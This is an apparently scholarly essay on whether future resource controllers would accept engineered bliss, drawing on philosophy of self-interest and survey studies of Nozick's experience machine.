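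More intense pleasure may need little extra power, at least in a human brain. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) reports on a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues, who concluded that effortful, goal-directed tasks use only 5% more energy than rest. That is about one extra watt. If bliss is similar, it depends much more on which cells are active than on how much energy the brain uses. This is only a guess, because the review was about mental effort. But even a brain that doubled its consumption would need just 40 W.

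Pleasure in a human brain presumably has some maximum intensity, and people may not want to reach it. The patient who found his happiness overwhelming near the top of the voltage range settled for less. A controller who did want more could try to enlarge her brain or replace it with one better suited to pleasure, and nobody knows where that would stop. A mind that used the galaxy's whole output would draw 5 × 10^35 times the power of a human brain. But she might doubt that such a mind would still be her. Forethought suggests that the best experiences could be so alien that most people could not have them, much as a bat cannot know what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. In that case, self-interest would give her no reason to pursue them, and she would want far less than the galaxy's output.

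The number of copies has no such natural limit. The Sun could power about 2 × 10^25 brains at 20 W each, and digital minds might need far less power. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the resources that could support 10^35 biological human lives could instead support 10^58 or more digital ones, so each digital life would need about 10^23 times fewer resources. A controller who wants one blissful life would therefore save almost all the resources by becoming digital, but one who wants as many blissful copies as possible would save nothing, because she would make 10^23 times as many.

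In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) ask what society might owe to mass-produced digital minds that would have far stronger claims to resources than any human being. Their claims would be stronger partly because a digital mind might live through hundreds of years of experience in a short period of clock time. But a controller could also turn herself into many such minds and use up her resources on her own pleasure long before the stars burn out.

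The desire for copies is strange, though, because the original feels no better when another copy wakes up. She may want copies as she wants more years of life if she thinks of them as herself, but if she thinks of them as other people, her desire is closer to wanting many children. She may also suspect that an exact duplicate of an experience adds nothing to the first, and so want only one. People have never had to decide any of this, so it is hard to say how common a linear desire for copies would be.

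### Do people want pleasure without limit?

There is better evidence about duration, because economists have long studied time discounting, the tendency to give later benefits less weight than earlier ones. If a person discounts at a constant rate r, then T years of steady bliss are worth

(1 − e^(−rT))/r

to her now. This is the saturating curve again, with 1/r in the place of k. At 3% a year, the first 1,000 years give her all but about one part in 10^13 of the value of bliss that lasts forever, so another 1,000 years would add nothing she cared about. At a hundredth of one per cent, 2,000 years are worth about 1.9 times as much as 1,000, which is close to linear. Any constant rate above zero gives a ceiling in the end, but with a low enough rate the ceiling could be very far away.

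Measured discount rates are high, but they fall as the delay grows. Thaler (1981), in *Some Empirical Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency*, asked people how much money they would want later in place of $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years, which imply yearly rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. If the rate keeps falling, the value of a longer period of bliss may never level off. For example, someone who gives a year that is t years away a weight of 1/(1 + t) values 2,000 years of bliss about 10% more than 1,000. Each further doubling adds about the same amount again, so the total grows without limit, though far more slowly than the number of years.

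These answers were about modest sums of money, and some of the impatience may have come from doubt about whether the money would arrive. People also discount the distant future because they expect to be dead by then. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who expect technology to extend their lives enormously might be more patient, since they might live to enjoy the benefits. A controller who felt secure for the next million years would lack one of the usual reasons to discount those years.

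When people judge whole lives, they seem to give length less weight than they would if every happy year counted equally. In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (Diener, Wirtz and Oishi, 2001), people read about a fictional woman who lived very happily and then died suddenly. Extending her life from 30 to 60 years made little difference to how good they thought it was. Adding five mildly pleasant years to the end of a very happy life made them rate it lower.

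People are also lukewarm about living much longer themselves. In the Pew Research Center's 2013 survey, *Living to 120 and Beyond*, 56% of American adults said they would not want treatments that let them live to at least 120, and 38% said they would. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years.

Both results count against the idea that most people want as many years as they can get, but neither comes close to testing a choice between 1,000 and 2,000 years of bliss. Many of Pew's respondents probably imagined being frail or outliving their friends, which an engineer would try to prevent. Rating a stranger's life is also different from deciding whether your own should end. A woman who saw in advance little difference between 1,000 and 2,000 years might still want another year in her thousandth happy year, and another after that. If she foresaw this, she might save the fuel for those extra years.

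Bostrom and colleagues suggest a different test in discussing power. They think most people would much rather be certain of having power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. A similar choice for bliss would be between a certain 1,000 years and a coin toss between 2,000 years and immediate death. Someone whose preferences were linear even over gambles would be indifferent between the two. Most people would surely take the certain 1,000 years, though some might do so simply because they dislike risk.

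Ordinary people therefore probably do not value their own pleasure linearly, at least over the lengths of life they can easily imagine. Controllers may differ from ordinary people. As Forethought points out, people who care about the distant future as much as the present tend to save more, so over time they could come to own a larger share of all resources. Many of them might be altruists, but some would just be very patient about their own interests. If one controller in a thousand wanted every year of bliss she could get, and all controllers owned equal shares, 99.9% of the resources could still go elsewhere. Her share would be larger if she had saved for centuries while the others spent.

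## Selfish desires that are about the world, not about feelings

So far, the only question has been how much bliss the galaxy owner would want. Premise 3 of the cheap-contentment argument is that controllers ultimately want only pleasure or contentment for themselves. If she also wants things for herself that are not feelings, even an excellent device that used very few of her resources would leave those wants unmet.

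Selfish desires about the world are very common. A woman who wants her husband to love her wants something for herself, but what she wants is a fact about him, and if he lied well enough she could feel loved without being loved. A collector who wants to own an original Vermeer would be dismayed to learn that his is a copy, though he has never been able to tell the difference. A politician may want to have governed her country, and a poet may want readers two hundred years after his death, when he will feel nothing. Even the desire to stay alive is partly about the world. If a doctor falsely tells a dying man he is cured, the man feels great relief but does not get the years he wanted.

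### What makes a desire selfish

Every desire belongs to someone, so that alone doesn't make a desire selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one leading account on which self-interest is the satisfaction of a person's self-regarding desires, but philosophers disagree about which desires those are. Much of what rulers want falls between a desire for one's own pleasure, which clearly qualifies, and a desire for a stranger's welfare, which clearly does not.

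The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad's essay "Egoism as a Theory of Human Motives" lists the desire for one's own happiness as only one of several egoistic motives. People also want to stay alive, respect themselves, own things, have power over others, and have others notice or love them. Broad pointed out that a man could want to stay alive even if he believed that nothing else existed, but he could want power over others only if he believed that there were others. A device that acts only on its owner's brain cannot give her power over anyone.

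In *Problems of the Self*, Bernard Williams calls a desire an "I-desire" if the person who has it cannot fully state what she wants without using "I" or an equivalent. The politician has an I-desire because she wants to be the one who governs. Her colleague wants the country to be well governed by whoever can do it, so that desire is not an I-desire.

Taken literally, this test lets in too much, because almost any wish can be reworded to include an "I". Someone who wants a stranger to recover could say "I want to live in a world where she recovers." Mark Overvold proposed a stricter rule in *Self-Interest and the Concept of Self-Sacrifice* (1980) to deal with a related puzzle. If a person's good is whatever she most wants, then a soldier who throws himself on a grenade because he most wants to save his friends has served his own interests, and deliberate self-sacrifice is impossible. Overvold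 therefore counted a desire only if the person wants something that could not be the case unless she existed at the time, and wants it because of her own part in it. This rule counts the politician's desire but excludes the poet's, because people can read him after he is dead.

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes the Success Theory, on which all of a person's preferences about her own life count towards her good, whether or not she can tell that they have been satisfied. Parfit imagines an exile who will never hear from his children again. If an avalanche kills one of them, then on this theory it is not bad for the exile himself, however much he wanted his children to do well. But suppose he tried hard to be a good father, and his mistakes leave one child unemployable and turn another into a petty thief. He has then failed at something he badly wanted to do with his own life,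 so on the Success Theory his life has gone worse, although he will never know. Parfit thinks the same is true if the children's troubles begin after their father dies, since his death only guarantees that he will not find out.

Overvold and Parfit disagree about what is good for the poet, but a forecast of what people will do does not depend on who is right. The painter Turner wanted a separate gallery for his pictures. Parfit finds it implausible that the lack of such a gallery more than a century after Turner's death harmed him, but thinks Turner could rationally have pursued the gallery at some cost to his own happiness. A controller who wants a monument may likewise use a galaxy's resources to build it, even if doing so makes them less happy.

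### Butler, Feinberg and the pleasure of getting what one wants

Psychological hedonists reply that people want love, power and galleries only for the good feelings that come with them. The classic answer comes from Joseph Butler, who in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726) separates self-love, the general desire for one's own happiness, from particular desires such as hunger, ambition and revenge.

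1. People enjoy some things and not others. They enjoy eating food but would not enjoy swallowing a stone.
2. The difference is that they have an appetite for food and none for stones.
3. The appetite was therefore there before the enjoyment, and it was for the food itself.
4. So people desire things other than their own happiness, and someone who had only self-love would have nothing to enjoy.

Butler applies this to selfish people as much as to kind ones. An ambitious man wants honour, which is something outside him, just as a kind man wants his neighbour to be well. Butler also observes that people rush into certain ruin to destroy an enemy as well as to save a friend, which suggests that they are not pursuing their own happiness in either case.

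The argument is weakest at step 3. In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson object that even if the pleasure of a meal depends on a prior desire for food, a person might want the food only because she expects to enjoy it. Step 2 is not true of every pleasure either. Someone who walks into a garden may enjoy the scent of the roses without having wanted to smell anything. Wireheading would be a more extreme case if engineers could produce pleasure in a person who had wanted nothing beforehand. Butler may still have found a real constraint on engineers, because the hotspot experiments only increased a pleasure that sugar had already started.

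Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, suggests that the hedonist's view seems obvious because people usually feel pleased when they get what they want, and so easily conclude that they wanted the pleasure all along. Borrowing from William James, he compares the pleasure to the coal an ocean liner burns while crossing the Atlantic. Nobody thinks the liner makes the crossing in order to burn coal.

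Feinberg also retells a story about Abraham Lincoln, who supposedly stopped his coach to pull some piglets out of a bog while their mother squealed. Lincoln called this the essence of selfishness, because he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had driven on. Feinberg replies that rescuing the pigs could give Lincoln peace of mind only because he already cared about them. This reply has the same gap as Butler's argument. Perhaps the noise simply upset Lincoln and he wanted to stop being upset, in which case earplugs would have worked as well.

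Feinberg also argues that a desire for nothing except satisfaction would be empty. If satisfaction is the feeling of getting what one wants, a man who wants only satisfaction wants the feeling of getting the feeling of getting something, and so on without end. Feinberg imagines such a man, Jones, who cares nothing for knowledge, nature, art, sport, business, company or other people's misery and wants only to be happy. Feinberg expects Jones to be wretched, because happiness tends to come to people while they are busy with something else.

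The engineer's device could give Jones all the pleasure he wanted without his having to be interested in anything. Premise 3 is exactly true of him, but he is hard to imagine, which suggests that it is exactly true of very few people.

A hedonist can escape the regress by saying that people want pleasant sensations, such as the warmth of a bath. Feinberg agrees that this version is coherent but thinks it is plainly false. It is hard to believe that the Christian martyrs who walked out to face the lions were looking for pleasant sensations.

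### The deceived businessman

Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman, from his paper "Me and My Life" (1994), is a harder case for the hedonist. The man dies happy, believing that his family loved him and that his colleagues and community respected him. In fact everyone he trusted despised him and pretended otherwise for their own gain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, by Lorenzo Buscicchi, compares him with a second man who had identical experiences but whose family and colleagues really did love and respect him. If hedonism about well-being is true, the two lives were equally good for the men who lived them, which most people find hard to accept.

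Hedonists have reasons to distrust that reaction. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that it is partly a moral judgement, because the honest life contributes more to the world. Buscicchi adds what he calls the freebie problem. Both lives contain the same pleasure, so choosing the honest one sacrifices no pleasure, and anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose it. Kagan himself wondered whether the deception made the man's life go worse without making the man worse off.

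These replies address what was good for the businessman, but premise 3 is about what he wanted. He presumably wanted his wife to love him, and she did not. A hedonist may suspect that he only wanted to feel loved. Suppose a friend had told him the truth when he was fifty and offered him a pill to make him forget it. If he had only ever wanted to feel loved, he would take the pill and want nothing more. Some people might do that, but others would rather start again with people who were sincere, even if it took years and might not work.

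The freebie problem is also less comforting to someone who hopes that controllers will leave a surplus. When people can choose the truth without giving anything up, even the faintest preference can decide the choice, so it is a poor measure of how much they value the truth. But a controller who has met all her other wants gives up almost nothing by acting on a faint preference. If she slightly prefers real admirers to imaginary ones, and a million to a thousand, this preference might decide how she uses most of her resources, as a faint linear desire did in the earlier model.

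### Fulfilled desires and satisfied people

A desire is fulfilled when what is desired happens. A person feels satisfied when she believes that it has happened and is pleased about it. People use the word "satisfied" for both because they usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. The businessman felt satisfied although his desires were unfulfilled. Parfit mentions that George Eliot knew she was a successful novelist but was always dissatisfied with her achievements. Feinberg thinks people "far too often" get what they wanted and feel no satisfaction, or feel bitter.

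A false belief that one's husband is faithful does not fulfil the desire that he be faithful. It could fulfil only a desire to believe that he is. Some people seem to want only that belief, and avoid asking. Others hire a detective, knowing that the report may make them miserable. According to Parfit, people may want recognition for a similar reason, since without it they cannot be sure that they have written a masterpiece. These people value applause as evidence, so a machine that simulated it would be useless to them.

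Bliss might not satisfy even a desire that is entirely about one's own mind. Parfit recounts that Sigmund Freud, near the end of his life, refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confused and euphoric. Freud wanted the experience of thinking clearly, but the engineer's device would have given him euphoria instead.

A forecast should distinguish between a false belief that a controller already holds and one that she is offered. If she wrongly believes that her subjects adore her, she will stop spending resources on winning them over, just as she would if they did adore her. But if she wants actual adoration, she has no reason to accept an offer to give her that false belief, just as a man with a leaking roof would not pay to believe that it was sound. She would have to acquire the belief by accident or be tricked into it, and an adviser who wanted to use the galaxy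 for something else would have a strong motive to trick her. Her resources might then become available for other ends, but she would be no closer to getting what she wants.

### Could pleasure make the other desires fade?

Matthew Silverstein, whose defence of hedonism Buscicchi discusses, accepts that people seem to want more than pleasure but thinks that pleasure shapes how all their desires form. A child might learn, for example, that sincere friends stay around longer than false ones. She comes to want sincere friends, and still wants them even in an odd imaginary case where false ones would feel just as good.

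Many desires may well begin this way, but their origin does not change what they are for. A woman whose parents once paid her to practise the piano may now want to play Schubert well, and money will not satisfy that desire. Feinberg makes the same point about motives in general, which are selfish or unselfish because of their aim, not their origin. Buscicchi notes that Silverstein's full claim depends on psychological hedonism, whose defenders must assume that people have unconscious desires for pleasure that nobody has demonstrated. He finds a weaker claim plausible, that people refuse the experience machine partly because the thought of plugging in is unpleasant.

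A more practical version of the reply is that if pleasure formed these desires, they may fade once people get pleasure without satisfying them. A widower who longs for company in November might hardly think about it by May, when he has a new job and is sleeping well. The galaxy owner might still want monuments when first putting on the device, but forget about them within a week.

The evidence from brain stimulation is mixed. Portenoy's patient neglected nearly everything else in her life for the stimulation, but she pleaded to have the device kept from her, which suggests that she still cared about the rest. The compulsions of patients on Parkinson's drugs suggest that a desire can persist without a matching amount of pleasure. However, these patients are unusual, and nobody has observed how feeling wonderful for a year affects a healthy person's ambitions.

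If the ambitions did fade, the device would have removed them without fulfilling them, and anyone who foresaw this would have a reason to refuse it. Few fathers would want an engineer to stop them caring whether their daughters loved them. A promise that they would never regret it would be a weak reason to accept. Parfit describes an evening on which he could either go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and would not regret either choice. If a lack of regret proved that he had chosen the better evening, each evening would have been better than the other, which is impossible. Similarly, the galaxy owner might be glad of the device once she was wearing it, but she might have been just as glad if she had refused it.

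Some controllers may find the offer more tempting because of their theory of what is good for them. In *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*, Lowe and Stenberg (2017) ask whether people who believe that their good consists in getting what they want should want to form a desire to plug in. A controller who held this view, and cared about her own good above everything else, might decide that she would be better off with a desire she could easily satisfy than with an ambitious one she might never fulfil.

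### What imaginary cases can settle

Sober and Wilson do not think that cases like these can refute psychological hedonism. Most people would rather have the honest businessman's life, but a hedonist can say that these people find the thought of living as a dupe horrible now, even though the life would feel pleasant at the time, and so are choosing the more pleasant thought. A hedonist can say the same about people who refuse Nozick's machine.

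Experiments are also hard to interpret. In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981), Batson and colleagues ran a test similar to the earplug test for Lincoln. Students watched a young woman apparently receive electric shocks and could offer to take her place. Among students who were free to leave after two of the ten rounds, 91% of those who believed that her values and interests were like their own offered to help, compared with 18% of those who believed that she was very different. People who only wanted to stop feeling upset could have left, so this seems to count against hedonism. But a hedonist can answer that those who felt close to her expected to feel guilty if they left, and Sober and Wilson think such experiments leave the question open.

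Sober and Wilson look to evolution for a better argument. A parent who wanted only pleasure would have to notice that her child was in danger, feel bad about it, and help in order to stop feeling bad. A parent who also wants her child to be safe will help even when the bad feeling is weak or late. Sober and Wilson conclude that natural selection probably gave people some ultimate desires about others alongside the desire for pleasure. This argument is suggestive at best, since natural selection often preserves a mechanism that works well enough. But if it succeeds for the desire that one's children be safe, it may also succeed for desires for rank and survival, because rank and survival also affected how many children our ancestors raised.

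The hope for a surplus depends less on this dispute than it might seem. Even if the hedonist is right, and the galaxy owner refuses the device only because the thought of imaginary admirers disgusts her, she still spends the galaxy on real admirers. An engineer could offer to remove the disgust, but she would have to agree to that too.

### What powerful people are likely to want

Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks how people might live once machines can do everything for them. One reviewer complained that Bostrom focuses mostly on the values of people like himself, academics in rich Western societies, and says little about honour, the pleasure of hearing defeated enemies lament, or having as many descendants as there are stars in the sky.

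The complaint matters for premise 3 because future controllers may resemble past rulers more than academics. If people have to compete for control of a galaxy, those who would be happy with a quiet, pleasant life will probably drop out early. The first emperor of China had armies, palaces and the pleasures of his time, but still sent expeditions to find a drug that would let him live forever. But if everyone alive received an equal share of the stars, most controllers would be ordinary people. The same reviewer expects cultures to change so much that the desires of the far future may be hard to guess now.

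Some of the desires on the reviewer's list require something real, but not much of it. The collector needs one painting, and the only problem is that someone else may want it too. The politician's desire to have ruled requires even less. Once she has governed for four years, it will always be true that she did, and keeping it true takes no further resources. The desire for descendants as numerous as the stars may also require little, since only about 5,000 stars are visible to the naked eye. The biblical promise behind the phrase also mentions the sand on the seashore. If the world's beaches hold about 10^19 grains, that many descendants living on 10 kW each would need about one four-thousandth of the Sun's output.

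Love, honour and power depend on other people, whose willingness is harder to secure than the resources to support them. A million admirers using 10 kW each would need ten billion watts, a negligible amount for someone who owns a galaxy. She could even have engineers create people who adored her from birth, but she might find this no more flattering than praise from her own staff. If she wants people to admire her because they have decided she deserves it, she will have to do something admirable, and giving away most of her galaxy is an obvious option. Vanity might therefore leave resources for others when contentment had not.

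Some rulers also want to rule by right. Williams imagines asking an egoist what is so special about him, and the egoist answers, "I'm the Emperor." Williams counts this as autocracy, not egoism, because the man appeals to something other than his own interests. A controller who cares about her title in this way wants her claim to be valid, and she can't make it valid by giving herself a feeling or by acquiring another thousand stars.

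The desire to conquer is more troubling, because it can be satisfied only if other people lose. Feinberg thinks malice is no more selfish than kindness, since people have sacrificed themselves about as often to hurt others as to help them. A controller who insisted on real victims might keep a few planets and leave almost everything else for other ends. The resources left over would be close to what the argument for engineered contentment predicts, but the outcome would be a catastrophe for the people on those planets.

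The desires that could use up a galaxy are those for which there is always more to get. Someone may want as many descendants as possible, or the largest possible empire. Someone who wants to be as safe as possible can keep building defences, since each one makes her death a little less likely. Butler thought that people's passions easily exceed their capacity for enjoyment, and he called the excess useless. The excess adds no enjoyment, but Butler also describes a man who wants honour as an end and thinks no effort too great to obtain it. The engineer could give this man all the enjoyment he is capable of, and he would still want more honour.

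Competing for rank can take many resources or few, depending on whether the rivals can make a deal. Two controllers who each want the taller monument might use everything they own trying to outbuild each other. But each cares only about which monument is taller, and that wouldn't change if both cut their monuments to a thousandth of the height. An agreement that both could enforce would therefore free nearly all their resources, though one of them would still come second, as would happen without the deal. No such deal is possible with a controller who wants the tallest monument that anyone could build.

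It is hard to tell from history how common these unlimited desires are, because past rulers ran into other limits first. Alexander the Great turned back in India when his soldiers refused to go further, and nobody knows where he would have stopped if they had been willing.

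## The experience machine and what people say they would choose

Premise 4 of the cheap-contentment argument is that controllers would accept lasting pleasure or contentment if offered it. Nobody can make that offer yet, but researchers have asked students, online workers and philosophers about a similar imaginary offer, Robert Nozick's experience machine. The share who choose the machine ranges from 10% to 87% and depends heavily on the wording of the offer.

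### Nozick's two versions

Nozick first described the machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you feel as if you are writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. While you are inside, you believe it is all happening. Other people can plug in too, so you don't need to stay out for their sake, and Nozick tells readers to ignore the question of who would service the machines.

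Nozick asks whether you would plug into the machine for life, with short breaks, though people sometimes describe this as a two-year offer. In *The Examined Life* (1989) he dropped the breaks, so you choose once, for the rest of your life, and forget that you have chosen. Friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and a random setting can keep the future uncertain. He also ruled out comparisons with a life of torture, because almost anything would be better than that. He wanted to know whether life in the machine would be as good as the very best life outside it.

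Nozick expected readers to refuse, and in 1974 he gave three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor cruel. Finally, the machine confines people to a world made by other people and cuts them off from any deeper reality. He thought this explained why people quarrel so fiercely about psychoactive drugs, which some regard as small experience machines and others as a way to reach that deeper reality.

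Nozick then imagined further machines to supply what the first one lacked. A transformation machine would make you into whatever sort of person you wanted to be, and a result machine would produce any result in the world that you would have produced yourself. He found even these disturbing, because they would live people's lives for them. If robots design and build the galaxy owner's monuments, she may have had something like the result machine for years. She would then have already lost part of what Nozick thought would keep people from choosing the experience machine.

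Nozick argues against hedonism about well-being by predicting that people would refuse to plug into the experience machine and drawing a conclusion from this about what is good for them. Premise 4 concerns only the prediction.

### Why people refuse

The philosopher Dan Weijers tested the prediction on first-year marketing and philosophy students in 2012. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013) reports that of the 79 students who read Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (84%) preferred reality. Professional philosophers gave similar answers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which asked simply whether they would enter the machine. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, about 13% of the 1,642 respondents said yes or leaned that way, 77% said no, and 10% gave some other answer.

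Weijers also had his students explain their choice, and many of their reasons contradicted Nozick's description. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 34% of those who refused showed imaginative resistance, which means failing to accept some part of an imaginary case. They worried, for example, that the machine might break down or might not be very enjoyable. Another 9% thought it would be depressing to come out every two years. Weijers attributed the answers of a further 10% to an overactive imagination, because these students found the machine scary or unnatural. According to the encyclopedia, this may be unfair, since Nozick himself objected to the machine's artificiality.

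Training in philosophy does not seem to help people much in accepting the case as described or answering it consistently. Guido Löhr (2018) gave several versions of the case to philosophers and laypeople. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople rejected part of the description or added something to it. One philosopher answered that she could not ignore her husband and son, although participants were told to set such duties aside. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent than the laypeople across versions.

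Some philosophers also doubt that the machine would work as described. Bramble argues that it could not supply the pleasures of love and friendship, because computers are so bad at conversation and facial expressions. He also worries that if the machine erased enough memories to make its world convincing, it would replace your consciousness with someone else's, so plugging in would kill you.

We can't tell from these answers whether people value reality for its own sake, because the people who gave them were answering a different question from Nozick's. The answers are more useful for predicting whether people would accept a real machine. Nozick could declare that his machine was safe, but an engineer selling one would have to convince the buyer. The galaxy owner would ask whether the person who woke up in the machine would still be her. She would also ask who would guard the galaxy while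 she was inside, and her rivals would give her far more reason to worry about this than any student has. Centuries of safe use might settle some of her doubts. But even if every student who showed imaginative resistance had chosen the machine instead, a little under half of Weijers's sample would have accepted it.

### Refusing to leave

Status quo bias is a preference for an option because it is one's current situation. Weijers (2013) gives two examples in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*. In the first, researchers rewarded students at random with either a mug or a chocolate bar. Only about 10% accepted an offer to swap, although roughly half should have preferred the other reward. The second is a study of electricity customers, in which one group had a reliable, expensive supply and the other had a cheaper, less reliable one. Both groups saw the same six combinations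 of price and reliability. About 60% of each group preferred the one they already had, and only 6% wanted what the other group had.

One way to check for this bias is to reverse the choice, so that people already have the option they rejected. *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (De Brigard, 2010) does this with Nozick's machine. In De Brigard's wording, which *a response to experience machine* (2022) quotes, someone tells you that a mix-up has left you living in an experience machine meant for another person. You can stay connected and forget the conversation, or go back to your real life.

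De Brigard asked 72 American students whether they would want to return to their real life if they learned they had been living in an experience machine. Each student read one of three versions, with 24 students per version. Among those told nothing about their real life, 54% wanted to return to it, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education. Among those told they were really in a maximum security prison, 13% wanted to return, and among those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50% did.

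The 13% has become the best-known result, and writers often quote it as if it were the share of people who would leave the machine for real life in general. It represents three of 24 students, who chose to leave for a life in prison, the sort of dire alternative Nozick had ruled out. The version that doesn't describe the real life is a much better test. Thirteen of the 24 students given that version would leave, but with so few answers the true share could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

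By a rough estimate, 30% of people would stay in whichever state they are already in, whether that is reality or the machine. This assumes that everyone else either always chooses reality or always chooses the machine. The 16% of Weijers's students who would enter Nozick's machine are then the ones who always choose the machine, and the 54% of De Brigard's students who would leave his machine are the ones who always choose reality. The estimate could be well off, because the two groups of students came from different countries, and De Brigard's machine offered more of the same life while Nozick's offered anything one likes.

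De Brigard seems to go too far when he concludes that Nozick's case gives no evidence that people value contact with reality. About half of his students said they would leave the only life they could remember for one they knew nothing about except that it was real. When he told another group that life outside was not at all like the life they knew, 59% chose to stay in the machine, compared with 46% of the first group. Status quo bias would produce such an increase, but with samples this small it could also be due to chance.

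In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds risk aversion as a second explanation. Someone may refuse the machine because she knows roughly what her present life holds but can only guess what life in the machine would be like. A controller with a superb life would have a lot to lose if that guess were wrong.

### Choosing for a stranger

De Brigard's version is also biased, but toward the machine, because it makes the machine the status quo. Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether. In his version, a stranger called Boris has just learned that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and will forget having chosen. Weijers asked 77 students which would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects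 on anyone else, and about 55% chose the machine.

This is 40 percentage points more than the share who accepted Nozick's original offer. Weijers used intermediate versions to find the source of the difference, as reported in the slides *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018). Removing distracting details from the story, while still asking students about their own lives, raised acceptance by 16 points. Asking about a stranger raised it by another 12, and giving the stranger a past divided between the machine and reality raised it by 12 more.

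The first step matters most for premise 4, because a controller will be deciding for herself. It implies that about a third of students would think the machine the best choice for them once the story was tidied up. The rise when they judged for Boris also matters somewhat, because controllers will have advisers. An adviser may well recommend a life she would not choose for herself, perhaps because she wouldn't have to give anything up.

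In an earlier version, from 2011, students were told that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions and faced tough situations, whereas in the later one they were told only that it felt as if they did. Of the 124 students given the earlier version, 60% chose the machine for Boris, compared with 55% for the later one. A machine that left people some real choices would answer one of Nozick's objections, made in 1989, that nobody in it would choose anything freely. But the difference between 60% and 55% is too small to show that many students cared about having real choices.

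### How much pleasure is reality worth?

Boris's machine offered far more enjoyment than his real life. Someone who chose it for him might still think that reality is good for people, but that this much pleasure outweighs it. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) therefore changed the story so that Boris would be exactly as happy either way, and gave it to 81 people on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Of these, 73 said he should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight had evidently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

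Rowland did not let participants answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a convinced hedonist would say. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this mistake severely undermines the study. Rowland reasonably replies that if participants had thought the choice made no difference, they should have split about evenly between the two boxes, and they plainly did not. They also had to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said Boris might as well toss a coin.

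The more serious difficulty is the freebie problem, as with the deceived businessman, because Boris gave up nothing to have reality. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, argue that this problem makes such thought experiments unfit for their purpose. A preference for reality is common, since 90% of people chose it, but it may be only strong enough to decide between otherwise equal options.

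Let r be the smallest amount of extra pleasure that would persuade someone to give up reality for the machine. Rowland's survey shows that r is above zero for most people. Weijers's survey suggests that for about half of them, at least when they judge for someone else, r is less than the difference in pleasure between an ordinary life and a vastly more enjoyable one. None of these surveys measured r, which would require raising the amount of pleasure step by step and recording when each person accepted the machine. Some people might refuse it however much pleasure it offered.

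The galaxy owner's r may hardly matter, because she may not have to choose between pleasure and reality. An engineer who can put her in permanent bliss can presumably do so while she walks around her own palace. Her bliss would then be the same in or out of the tank, as in Rowland's version of the story, and even a very faint preference for reality would keep her out.

### A pill in place of a tank

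*Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) compared the machine with less disruptive ways to feel good. In the survey, 29% of people accepted the machine, but 53% accepted a pill that would give them pleasurable experiences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the two offers test different things. The pill greatly changes how people feel but leaves them in touch with the real world. They give up feelings that suit their circumstances. A man on the pill might be delighted at his brother's funeral, but he would still know he was at a funeral.

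The comparison with Nozick's machine may well be unfair as evidence about hedonism, but the pill is much closer to engineered contentment than the machine is. The device in the galaxy owner's case produces bliss and creates no illusions, so the machine is too demanding a test of whether she would accept it, and 53% is a better starting point than 16% or 29%. People are also used to taking pills, which presumably raised the 53%, though the device might become just as familiar.

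People seem to accept an offer more readily when it changes less of their lives, which is a problem for the argument because such an offer may also free fewer galaxies. A woman in Nozick's tank has no use for a real monument, because she can have the experience of owning one, whereas a woman who takes the pill still lives in her galaxy, knows what she owns, and may go on building out of habit or because she still wants the result. Suppose that half of all controllers would take the pill and a sixth would enter the tank. If everyone in the tank but only a quarter of those on the pill stopped using their galaxies, the tank would free slightly more galaxies than the pill.

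### Objections to the surveys

Basil Smith (2011) objected that De Brigard's survey groups were very small, that De Brigard gave little information about how he ran the experiment, and that all the participants were students. Weijers's larger and better-documented surveys address the first two objections, and Smith's own survey partly addresses the third. Smith tested people of various backgrounds in two countries on a similar reversed case, and 71% chose to stay in the machine, compared with 59% of De Brigard's students in the version that stressed how different life outside would be. Weijers points out that Smith put more emphasis on having to start life anew, which could explain most of the difference.

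Smith also thought that De Brigard's students might have had a good reason to stay in the machine, since leaving would have meant losing everyone they knew and every place they were fond of. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) presents rationally holding on to things one values as a rival explanation to status quo bias. Smith's experiments showed that such losses can make the bias look larger than it is, though Weijers thinks some of the bias would remain without them.

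Weijers then tested how much people's attachments matter. He described a machine that was vastly more enjoyable than life and free of illness, but in which all the people were simulated, and asked 140 American online workers what would be best for them. Of these, 42% accepted a permanent place. He gave 101 others the same offer but added that their family and friends had already gone into their own machines and would never be in contact again, and that they would meet enhanced versions of these people in the machine. Of this group, 68% accepted.

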